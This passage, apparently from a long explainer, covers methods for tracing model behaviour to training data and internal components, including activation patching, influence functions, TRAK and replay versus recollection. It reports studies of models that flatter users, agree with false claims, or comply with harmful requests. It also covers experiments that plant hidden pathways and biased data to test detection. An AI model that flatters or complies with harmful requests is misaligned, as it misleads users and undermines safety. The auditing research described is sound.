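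Nutter and colleagues list "etiological validity" as one of the limits of their method, because a misaligned model made by grafting may not have acquired its misalignment the way a commercial model would.

### What activation patching can locate

A developer who still has the model from before the change can also compare its internal workings with those of the new one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) proposes standards for doing so. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues argue in it that most methods for explaining AI systems examine one model at a time, and so can't show whether a feature of the new model was already in the old one. Laws such as the EU AI Act add to the need for such comparisons by requiring developers to document the chain of causes behind serious incidents.

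They set out ten requirements. For example, the explanation must be based on the same measurements of both models and hold up across seeds and rewordings of the prompts. It must also be specific to the training change, include causal claims that an intervention could refute, and identify when the change first appeared. Every claim should be traceable to its data and make clear whether it rests on a correlation or an intervention.

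To illustrate the requirements, they fine-tuned small models on harmful medical advice that plays down symptoms. They measured how often a model recommended urgent care in response to 93 prompts describing emergencies. The main model, with half a billion parameters, did so 29% of the time before fine-tuning. The rate fell after fine-tuning, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

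The researchers also trained a *placebo*, a copy of the original model fine-tuned on correct medical advice with identical settings. Its rate didn't change significantly, so fine-tuning on medical conversations doesn't by itself make a model stop recommending urgent care. But the interval for the placebo's change ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so correct advice may well have had its own effect.

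Comparing the two models revealed things that examining the new model alone did not. The researchers calculated how much each word in a prompt influenced the new model's answer, and "headache" scored highest. Subtracting the old model's scores showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most. Of the twenty internal features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the twenty most active in the new model, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't see what training has suppressed.

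The most direct causal test was *activation patching*. A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are called activations. The researchers ran the old and new models on the same prompt and, at every token, replaced the new model's activations at one layer with the old model's. They chose the third-to-last layer, where the two models differed most.

| Patch | Effect on urgent-care recommendations |
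|---|---|
| Old activations into the new model, third-to-last layer | Rose 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4) |
| Old activations into the new model, third layer | No significant change |
| Old activations into the placebo, third-to-last layer | No significant rise |
| New activations into the old model, third-to-last layer (*reverse patching*) | Fell 18.3 points |

The patches that had an effect worked in both directions, and the results were stable over three seeds. Together with the control at the early layer, this is good evidence that the activations at the later layer carry a substantial part of the change in behaviour. The change may have begun in an earlier layer, because a layer's activations include the results of all previous layers.

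Patching can't show which training caused the difference in activations. If the company patched its old release's activations into the new one and the model stopped agreeing with false claims, either the reward or the new fine-tuning data might have changed those activations. Any training that led to the same activations would give the same result. Ciaperoni and colleagues' evidence that harmful advice was responsible would be just as strong without patching, because they made both models themselves, changed nothing else between them, and didn't see the same drop with the placebo.

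The researchers also searched the fine-tuning data for examples that resembled one bad answer or pushed the weights in a similar direction. In one of the top matches, the assistant told a patient with chest pressure spreading to the jaw to relax and wait. Such examples may plausibly have contributed to the bad answer, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining the model without them.

### Interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism

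Patching might also mislead an auditor about what normally produces the behaviour. An altered activation may be unlike any the model normally produces, and could trigger parts of the network that play no role in ordinary use. The expected answer would then come from those parts rather than from the ones that normally produce it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this can happen and whether anyone could notice by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual activation could switch it on. After each intervention, Liu and Chen turned the pathways off and checked whether the answer flipped. If it did, the intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two simple tasks,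 making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing "he" or "she".

Optimised interventions were especially prone to the problem. One popular method searches for the direction in a model's activations that best controls its answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of this method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. When Liu and Chen barred the method from the directions the model actually used, it still succeeded on some examples, and most of those successes also came through planted pathways.

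On the pronoun task, two measures of how far an altered activation lies from the model's normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting successes that came through a planted pathway. Given one such success and one genuine success, they ranked the planted-pathway success as more unusual only 21–46% of the time. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

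They had more success looking downstream of the intervention. Their test restricts each later unit to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It identified wrong-mechanism successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing, when the pathway pushed single units out of their range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

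In unmodified models, the same test found that none of the successful full activation patches relied on units outside their normal range, and at most 0.8% of successes with the other standard methods did. The exception was the restricted search in one 7-billion-parameter model, where the test flagged about 30% of successes on the verb task. But in models with planted pathways, the test missed at least 97% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved only unusual combinations, so the low figures can't rule out such successes in unmodified models.

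The reassurance also applies less directly to comparisons between an old and a new model. Liu and Chen patched activations from one prompt into another within a single model. Ciaperoni and colleagues patched one model's activations into a different model, whose later layers had changed during fine-tuning and may never have received such activations. Their reverse patch and early-layer control make an accidental result less likely, but neither tests for a wrong mechanism.

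### From training data to a component, and on to behaviour

A researcher can connect a component with its origin in training by changing the data and seeing what happens to the component. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for *induction heads*, small parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "B".

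They estimated how much each training example contributed to a given head by calculating how the head's performance would change if the example had slightly more weight. They then checked the estimates by retraining four Pythia models, which have between 14 and 160 million parameters, through the period when the heads form. In some runs they cancelled the effect of the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they added extra copies. They kept the original seeds and data order. They also removed or duplicated the same number of randomly chosen examples, to check that changes in the heads weren't caused simply by removing or duplicating data.

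Removing the high-scoring examples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random changes had little effect. Many of the high-scoring examples were extremely repetitive, such as database entries, XML files and strings of meaningless repeated letters. Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe these patterns and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the heads' scores by 10–16% in all four models. This supports the claim that repetitive text in general, not just these particular examples, speeds up the formation of induction heads.

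The evidence for a claim about particular examples is much weaker. Chen and colleagues describe the deleted examples as necessary for the heads, but the heads in the altered models eventually reached scores similar to those in the other models. The heads kept developing even when the researchers cancelled 95% of the examples in part of the period. High-scoring examples from earlier or later in training also worked as replacements for those from the critical steps. The particular examples affected when the heads appeared, but the training data as a whole seems to have ensured that they would appear. An auditor who found the highest-scoring examples for a head could say that they made it appear sooner, but not that the model would have lacked it without them.

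The method has been tested by retraining for these small models only. Chen and colleagues only calculated the scores and inspected the top examples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The scores also leave out indirect effects, in which an example changes an earlier component that the head depends on.

Chen and colleagues also examined how the heads affect the model's behaviour. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads underlie *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Data changes that weakened the heads also weakened this ability, and changes that strengthened the heads improved it. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the heads matter for in-context learning, but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

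As with the exclamation marks, repetitive text might improve the heads and in-context learning by separate routes, so that the two rise and fall together without either causing the other. Changing the training data can't rule this out, because the data could affect each separately, but switching off the heads in a trained model can. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova in which doing so impaired the ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Switching off the heads therefore links them to the behaviour, while retraining links them to the data.

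## Can the effect of training data be estimated without retraining?

Chen and colleagues ranked training examples by calculation and used retraining only to check the ranking. Retraining is a more direct test but takes far longer. The invented company's fine-tuning set has 50,000 examples, so measuring each one's effect by leaving it out would take 50,000 additional runs per seed. *Training data attribution* methods measure or estimate how much particular training data contributed to a model's behaviour, and most are designed to avoid those runs.

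### Leaving out one example

Let θ(D) be the weights that result from training on a data set D, and let m be some measurement of the model, such as its behaviour rate or its loss on a test question. The *leave-one-out influence* of an example z is

m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)).

If the random choices stay the same, this is the but-for test applied to a single example.

An *influence function* estimates the same quantity from the finished model alone. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017. It calculates how the weights would change if the example counted slightly less, then extrapolates to removing it completely.

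Suppose training finds the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples, J(θ). Reducing the weight of z by a small amount ε means minimising J(θ) − εL<sub>z</sub>(θ) instead, where L<sub>z</sub> is the loss on z. At the new minimum the slope must be zero:

∇J(θ) − ε∇L<sub>z</sub>(θ) = 0.

As ε grows, the minimum moves so that this stays true. Differentiating at ε = 0 shows that the weights move at the rate H<sup>−1</sup>∇L<sub>z</sub>(θ*), where H, the *Hessian*, is the curvature of J. Removing the example completely corresponds to ε = 1/N, so

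θ(D without z) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L<sub>z</sub>(θ*).

The slope ∇L<sub>z</sub> measures how strongly the example moves the weights, and H measures how strongly the data as a whole limits that movement. The estimated effect on a test question is the shift in the weights multiplied by the slope of the loss on that question.

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate is. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number x is (θ − x)². The best θ is the average, 4. Without the 10, it is 2. The slope of the loss on 10 at θ = 4 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the curvature is 2, so the influence function gives

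4 + ¼ × (−12)/2 = 2.5.

The estimate has the right direction but only three quarters of the true size, because it uses the curvature from all four points, including the 10 being removed. With N points, it captures (N − 1)/N of the true shift, which is 99.9% for a thousand points. It is less accurate for large groups; adding up the estimates for half the points gives only half of the true shift from removing them together.

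Estimates of the effect on a test point's loss can be even less accurate. For a test point at 3, the loss is 1 whether θ is 4 or 2, so removing the 10 doesn't change it. The formula multiplies the test slope of 2 by the estimated shift of −1.5 and predicts that the loss will fall by 3, to −2, but a squared error can't be negative. This problem is smaller with large data sets because removing a single example usually moves the weights very little.

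### What influence functions track in a neural network

The derivation assumes that there is one best setting of the weights, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. Neural networks generally violate all three assumptions. The number of entries in H is also the square of the number of weights, so H is too big to store for a large model. Researchers approximate it and add a constant, called *damping*, to make it invertible. Damping shrinks the estimated shift. In the four-number example, a damping of 1 raises the curvature from 2 to 3 and changes the estimate from 2.5 to 3.

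Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates often disagree with retraining. They identified five sources of disagreement. Two are ordinary errors: extrapolating along a straight line and solving the equations only approximately. The other three arise because the formula and retraining answer different questions:

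- Retraining starts again from the initial weights and may reach a different solution, while the formula describes changes near the finished weights.
- Damping favours solutions close to the finished weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining may come from fitting the other examples better.

In their experiments, these three differences were much larger than the two errors. Bae and colleagues therefore described a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the result of adjusting the finished model to fit z less well, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving its weights. An influence function approximates this result well.

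To test this, they removed randomly chosen examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers. The table gives the correlation between the influence function's estimate of the change in test loss and the actual change under each of three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
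| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With twenty removals per network, unrelated numbers would give a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95% of the time. Most of the retraining results are therefore compatible with no relationship.

The PBRF can help someone find mislabelled examples, but it doesn't describe a model trained without them. Like the grafts in Nutter and colleagues' experiments, it starts with a finished model and alters it. A large influence score therefore doesn't show an auditor that the model would have behaved differently if a particular conversation had been left out of training.

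Later work has partly accepted this reading. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats influence functions for language models as approximations of the PBRF, and a survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still reports that the original form performs poorly in practice. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offer another possible explanation for the low correlations in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, arguing that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large data set has a tiny effect, which random variation between runs can easily hide.

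The company's 5,000 flattering conversations raised the behaviour rate by 3 points compared with repeats of other data. If each contributed equally, one conversation would add 0.0006 points, while the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Detecting one conversation's average effect would take about 460 million runs per group, by the earlier formula. Speck and Shepard could measure a single row's effect on predictions only because they used twin runs with the same seed and a measure closely tied to the row's text.

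Both explanations could be correct. Averaging over many retrained models would help separate them, because it removes the noise but leaves any difference between the questions. In small experiments, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common attribution methods could approximate the whole distribution of leave-one-out results well. Noise is therefore a serious part of the explanation, though these experiments don't settle how large a part it is for language models.

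### Following the training run

*Unrolled differentiation* takes the path of training into account. It goes through the actual run step by step and tracks how the weights would have responded if one example had counted slightly less at each step that used it. If r<sub>t</sub> is the response so far, η the learning rate and H<sub>t</sub> the curvature at step t, then for training on all N examples at every step

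r<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − ηH<sub>t</sub>) r<sub>t</sub> + (η/N) ∇L<sub>z</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>).

The first term carries forward the response from earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of giving the example less weight at the current step. Suppose the four-number model starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, so that each step moves θ half the remaining distance to 4. The formula gives these estimates for training without the 10.

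| Steps | θ with the 10 | Estimated θ without it | Actual θ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1.81 | 1.51 |
| Many | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The first estimate is exact, whereas an influence function would give 0 after one step. As training goes on, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function's 2.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the two estimates also come to agree for neural networks, except in directions where the loss is flat. Their assumptions include a suitably decreasing learning rate and convergence to a local minimum. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. Influence functions can therefore be useful even when there are many solutions, because they describe the response near the solution that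 a particular run reached.

Unrolled differentiation estimates the result of something close to a same-seed twin, a run with the same initial weights and batch order in which only the weight given to one example changes. This makes it better suited to a claim about a single run than a method that averages over runs. However, it extrapolates from a tiny change in that weight to removing the example completely. If the run is as sensitive as Kwok and colleagues found early training to be, the actual twin may reach a solution that no linear estimate would predict.

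It also requires curvature information from throughout the run, so it takes more computation than an influence function. Even methods that use only a finished checkpoint take one or two extra passes over the training set, which often require more computation than the fine-tuning did, according to *Traceprop* (2026). *Traceprop* reduces this computation by saving compressed copies of the gradients that training calculates anyway. A company has to decide to save them before it knows which behaviours it will want to explain.

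### Datamodels and TRAK

*Datamodels*, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use many actual training runs to estimate the effects of training data. Researchers train thousands of models on different subsets of the data, record some output of each model, and fit a linear equation that predicts this output based on which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient estimates its average effect across those subsets and runs, so it supports a general claim about the training recipe.

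A linear equation can't represent backup causes. In the example with two suppliers, the behaviour rate was 4% with neither data set and 13% with either or both. A linear equation fitted to those four results has a coefficient of 4.5 points for each set, and predicts 6.25% with neither and 15.25% with both. The coefficients equal the Shapley values and, like them, don't show that either set alone produces the full increase.

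Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the effect of training data with only a handful of trained models. Their method compresses each example's gradient by random projection and combines the results from those models. They report that it matches methods that need thousands of models, in tests on image classifiers and on language models such as BERT. TRAK estimates an average effect of the data and, unlike unrolled differentiation, doesn't reconstruct a particular run.

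Researchers often evaluate such methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They retrain models on random subsets of the data and check whether the method correctly ranks the subsets by the models' average output. A method that overstated every effect tenfold could still get a perfect score. A team choosing which data to inspect may need only the ranking, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model would have stayed under 10% also needs the size of the effect.

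### Comparing whole distributions

An average can miss important effects. Suppose every model trained on the full dataset agrees with 13% of false claims. Without a certain group of examples, 13% of models would agree with every false claim and the rest with none. Any method based on averages would give those examples an influence of zero, even though they prevent some models from agreeing with every false claim.

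Mlodozeniec and colleagues define *distributional influence* as the difference between two distributions of results, one from training with the examples and one from training without them. The difference could be in the mean or the variance, or it could be the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the results in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In the version they use, this distance is about 34 percentage points for the group of examples above.

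One method estimates how results would be distributed across training runs if an example were removed. It trains several models on the full data and shifts each model's result by its estimated response to the removal. In one artificial problem, the example with the largest effect on the mean differed from the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter changed the mean only modestly but made the results much more variable. On handwritten digits, the method was used to select examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining without them did reduce it.

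Comparing the distributions of a model's outputs with and without a training change doesn't establish whether the change caused a particular output. Even an auditor who knew both distributions exactly would have only Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity.

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test. The test uses a result, such as a model's loss on a test question, to decide whether the model's training included a certain set of examples. The easier it is to tell, the more influential the examples are. The test can make two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other.

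Their hypothetical example shows why there may be no single ranking of influence. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average effects are equal. A developer who plans to train once would probably prefer to remove the first, but one who trains many models and releases the best would prefer to remove the second.

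Panda and colleagues argue that when training consists of many similar small steps, the trade-off between errors approaches the one faced when distinguishing two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The trade-off then depends on a single number, μ, which is the distance between the curves. If removing some conversations lowered the company's average behaviour rate by 2.8 points, the standard deviation across seeds, μ would have a magnitude of 1. A test that wrongly reported a removal 5% of the time would detect a real one about 26% of the time.

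Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the examples, so f-INE estimates it during a run on the full data. At many points in the run, it calculates how closely the gradient for a test question matches the gradient of a batch that includes the examples and that of a batch that leaves them out. It then tests how easy the two sets of scores are to tell apart. The "without" scores leave the examples out of only the gradient calculation, so both sets come from a model that trained on the examples.

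The researchers tested f-INE by adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method based on average gradient similarity. f-INE's scores also varied less across three seeds. This is good evidence that f-INE can find planted data, but recall doesn't show how much the model would change if a developer removed the highest-ranked examples. Planted behaviours can also make a method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) found that much of the apparent attribution signal came from confounds such as gradient size.

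Panda and colleagues treat variation in an example's score across runs as a defect in earlier methods. In one test, an example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. A team deciding which data to use in future needs a stable score. But an example might have mattered in one run and not in another, and a score that stayed the same would then be wrong about at least one of the two models.

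### Influence that changes sign during training

The same example can help a model at one stage of training and hurt it at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds. While it was learning the first distinction, training on "dog" improved its predictions about "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made those predictions worse.

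The researchers measured influence by sampling many slightly different sets of weights around each checkpoint. If the weights that did worse on "dog" also tended to do worse on "sparrow", training on one example helped the model with the other. To check these estimates, they retrained the network without one example and compared its losses throughout training with those of the original. The differences followed a pattern similar to the estimates. Removing an example only when its estimated influence peaked had a larger effect than removing it at other times.

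In Pythia language models, the estimated influence between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, also changed sign. The researchers didn't retrain those models, but they did intervene on a small language model. Giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the heads were beginning to form than it did earlier.

These results create a problem for scores that sum influence over a whole run, because opposite effects at different stages could cancel out. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility for unrolled methods. The total may still be correct for the finished model.

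### Skipping a whole stage

Developers often want to know whether to blame pretraining, fine-tuning or preference training, and not any one example. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model and one whose training skipped every update in that stage. Their estimate has four steps:

1. Record how much each update in the stage changed the weights.
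2. Carry each change forward through the later updates, taking into account curvature, momentum, weight decay and the learning rate.
3. Add up the resulting changes in the final weights.
4. Multiply the total by the slope of the performance measure at the finished model.

The first three steps don't depend on the test question, so a team can reuse their results for any behaviour it can express as a smooth measure.

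Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. If D is the total size of the changes made in the stage, the error is at most

½ L D² e<sup>2ηΛ(K − s)</sup>,

where L depends on how curved the loss and the performance measure are, η is the largest learning rate, Λ measures how unstable training is, and K − s is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Suppose ηΛ is 0.001. The exponential factor is then about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before it. The actual error may be far below the limit, but the estimate is much more trustworthy for a short, late stage than for pretraining.

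To check the method, the researchers trained models in three stages on different data, then retrained them, skipping each stage in turn. The table gives the correlation, across test items, between the estimated and actual effects.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

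The correlations show that the method often predicts which test items a stage affects most, but not that it gets the total effect right, since doubling every estimate would leave the correlations unchanged. The toxicity models were fine-tuned from a version of Gemma-3, and Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the method works for large models.

Skipping a stage also removes every change made in that stage. If the company skipped reinforcement learning and the flattery disappeared, the warmth reward might have caused the flattery, but so might another reward in that stage. The estimate also holds the later training data fixed, which is reasonable for a ready-made data set but not when the model generates that data itself.

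### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced an unintended behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and tested the result by retraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the model almost always refused harmful requests. After preference training, it still refused most of them, but it complied 7.6% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

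One method ranks preference pairs by comparing activations. For 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, researchers fed a harmful reply and a harmless one through the model as it was before preference training, then calculated the average difference in activations at one layer. They did the same for the accepted and rejected replies in each of the 378,341 preference pairs. A pair ranked highly if its difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference for the behaviour. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer accepted and a refusal rejected.

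This score measures similarity and doesn't estimate what would happen without the pair. The causal evidence comes from retraining from the same checkpoint with some pairs removed or with their accepted and rejected replies swapped. The table gives the rate of harmful replies for several ways of choosing the pairs.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
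|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity rated by a language model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activation probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, lowered the rate from 7.6% to 2.9%. The random removals gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so the loss of data or ordinary variation seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. This is strong evidence that these pairs as a group contributed to the behaviour. The evidence for the ranking of the methods is weaker, because the published error margins reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.

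Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by gradient similarity unexpectedly left a higher rate than removing only 12,000 of them. The additional 18,000 pairs may have been helping the model refuse, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

Reversing the pairs had the largest effect, but it also trains the model to refuse. Even reversing random pairs lowered the rate from 7.6% to 5.0%, so the probe's 1.7% should be compared with both figures.

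### Enough to produce a trait, or needed for it?

Xiao and Aranguri tested a ranking by removing the suspected data. Another test is to train on that data alone. Concept Influence, another method from 2026, ranks examples by their estimated effect on a model's internal representation of a trait. In some tests, fine-tuning on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of the data produced a stronger trait than fine-tuning on the full set.

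Less data can have a stronger effect because the rest of the data may have weakened the trait, as ordinary helpful conversations apparently did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with insecure code. The result shows that the selected data were enough to produce the trait under the new training conditions, but not that the model trained on the full set needed them to develop it.

Suppose the company ranks 10,000 conversations by their estimated effect on flattery and trains models on different parts of the set. These invented results show two possibilities.

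| Training data | If the top 1,000 were needed | If the others were a backup |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 13% | 13% |
| Top 1,000 only | 18% | 18% |
| Other 9,000 only | 4% | 13% |

Training only on the selected data gives the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. The company has to train on the other 9,000 conversations to tell the cases apart.

Training on only the selected conversations also changes either the number of steps or how often the model trains on each conversation. Comparing the result with training on 1,000 random conversations for the same number of steps would show whether the ranked conversations have more effect than random ones. It still wouldn't show what effect the ranked conversations had when they made up a tenth of the original set.

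To test a claim about the original model, the company should remove the selected conversations from the original mixture and retrain from the checkpoint where they were introduced, with the same seed if possible. If the flattery disappears in most such runs, the original model probably would not have learned it without those conversations. If it remains, the other conversations may have been enough to produce it.

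## What if the change also alters the data the model is trained on later?

Removing some conversations from a fine-tuning set leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, however, the model trains on its own replies, so an early change affects the finished model both by changing its weights and by changing the replies it later trains on. OpenAI's explanation of its models' goblin metaphors involves this kind of feedback loop.

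Suppose the company uses its warmth reward for only the first 100 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the finished model agrees with 13% of false claims. To measure the reward's effect, the team repeats the stage without it. After step 100, the team can train the new model either on the saved replies from the original run or on replies the new model writes itself. The finished model agrees with 12% of false claims if trained on the saved replies and 8% if trained on its own, so the estimated effect is either 1 percentage point or 5. The saved replies give the smaller estimate because they came from a model that the reward had already made warmer, and training on them passes on some of that warmth.

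*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes *replay*, in which the changed learner trains on the same later data as before, from *recollection*, in which it generates its own later data anew. The two give the same result when the data doesn't depend on the learner. Speck and Shepard trained on a fixed set of web text, so they didn't have to choose between the two. Methods that assume fixed data, such as influence functions, can at best estimate a replay effect.

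Collecting the later data again is closer to Lewis's account of counterfactuals than replaying the original data. After the small miracle that removes the reward, events follow the usual laws, so the model writes different replies. Under replay, someone has to keep supplying replies that the new model would not have written. Replay is still useful for measuring how much of the effect didn't depend on the later data.

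### Splitting the effect in two

Rege changes the weight of one training event, such as one reply used in one update, from 1 to 1 + ε. If ε is −1, the model still wrote the reply but learns nothing from it. Let *c* be one possible continuation, meaning all the data generated after that event. Q<sub>ε</sub>(*c*) is the probability that the changed learner generates *c*, given everything up to and including the event. V<sub>ε</sub>(*c*) is the result of interest, such as how often the finished model shows the behaviour, if the changed learner trains on *c*.

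The replay effect for the continuation that actually happened is

V<sub>ε</sub>(*c*) − V<sub>0</sub>(*c*).

The recollection effect averages over continuations, using each learner's own probabilities:

Σ Q<sub>ε</sub>(*c*) V<sub>ε</sub>(*c*) − Σ Q<sub>0</sub>(*c*) V<sub>0</sub>(*c*).

For a small change in weight, the product rule of calculus splits the recollection effect into two parts. If a dash marks the rate of change at ε = 0, the effect per unit of weight is

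Σ Q<sub>0</sub>(*c*) V′(*c*) + Σ Q′(*c*) V<sub>0</sub>(*c*).

The first sum is the average replay effect over the continuations that the original learner might have generated. The second corrects for the shift in the data. It is zero if the change doesn't affect the probabilities of the continuations, or if all the continuations lead to the same result.

The recollection effect is an average over possible futures, so it doesn't describe a released model's single counterpart. It resembles the company's test with 20 copies trained from one checkpoint, which also kept the model's actual history up to a point and let the rest vary.

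### An example with opposite signs

Rege shows that replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. The example is a *bandit*, a learner that repeatedly chooses between levers that may pay out. Lever 1 always pays and lever 2 nearly always does, so lever 1 is slightly better. The learner pulls lever 1 with probability *p*. When lever 1 pays, the learner raises the log-odds of pulling it, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by η/*p*, where η is the learning rate. When lever 2 pays, the learner lowers the same log-odds by η/(1 − *p*). If a pull doesn't pay, the log-odds stay the same. Dividing by the probability of the pull makes the learner take a larger step after a payout from a lever it rarely pulls.

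At the start *p* is 1/4, so the log-odds are −log 3. The learner pulls lever 1, which pays. The learning rate in this round is (log 3)/4, so the log-odds rise by log 3 to zero, and *p* becomes 1/2. For the second and last round, suppose the learning rate is 2 and lever 2's payout is 95%, since Rege gives only limits for both. The table compares this learner with one that ignores the first payout and so starts the second round with *p* still at 1/4.

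| Second round | Probability with first payout | Probability without it | Final *p* with first payout | Final *p* without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 pays | 50% | 25% | 98.20% | 99.90% |
| Lever 2 pays | 47.5% | 71.25% | 1.80% | 2.26% |
| Lever 2 doesn't pay | 2.5% | 3.75% | 50% | 25% |

With the first payout, *p* ends at 51.2% on average. Replay keeps the original probabilities for the second round and changes only the final values, which gives 51.6% without the first payout, so the payout seems to have made the learner slightly less likely to choose the better lever. In recollection, the learner that ignored the first payout pulls lever 1 only a quarter of the time in the second round, and its *p* ends at 27.5% on average. By this measure, the first payout raised the final probability by 23.7 points.

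Rege's theorem concerns small changes in weight, and for these too the replay and recollection effects have opposite signs. Giving the first payout 1% more weight lowers the final probability by 0.012 percentage points in replay. Correcting for the shifted data adds 0.258 points, so the recollection effect is an increase of 0.246 points.

### How large is the correction?

The example depends on unusually large steps, since a single payout moves *p* from 50% to 98%. Rege also proves that in a bandit of this kind, the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate. If *p* stays between 25% and 75% and the learning rate is a constant η, the gap for the final value of *p* is at most 4*n*²η², where *n* is the number of rounds left. With η = 0.01 and one round left, that is 0.0004, while the replay effect can be as large as 0.01. With 100 rounds left, the limit is 4, which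 is too large to be useful, so a small learning rate is not enough to make replay safe in a long run.

In one experiment, accounting for an example's effect on later data barely changed an estimator's accuracy. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived an estimator for reinforcement learning with one term for an example's effect on later updates and another for its effect on later data. They trained two simulated walking robots for two rounds, then retrained them without various subsets of the data, letting the changed robots collect new data. The estimator's linear datamodeling scores, which measure how well its predictions match the retraining results, were 0.192 and 0.218 with both terms, and 0.191 and 0.218 without the term for later data.

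This is evidence that the correction is not always large, but the changed robots had only one round to collect different data. Both versions also predicted the results of retraining only weakly, with scores around 0.2. The researchers say the correction may matter more in other settings. In a simulated moon landing, they found examples that looked harmful over a short period of training but helped over a longer one.

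### What saved data can and can't reveal

Rege proves that a company cannot, in general, calculate the recollection effect from its records without training again. This holds even if the company knows the probability of every continuation in the original process and the result of replaying each one.

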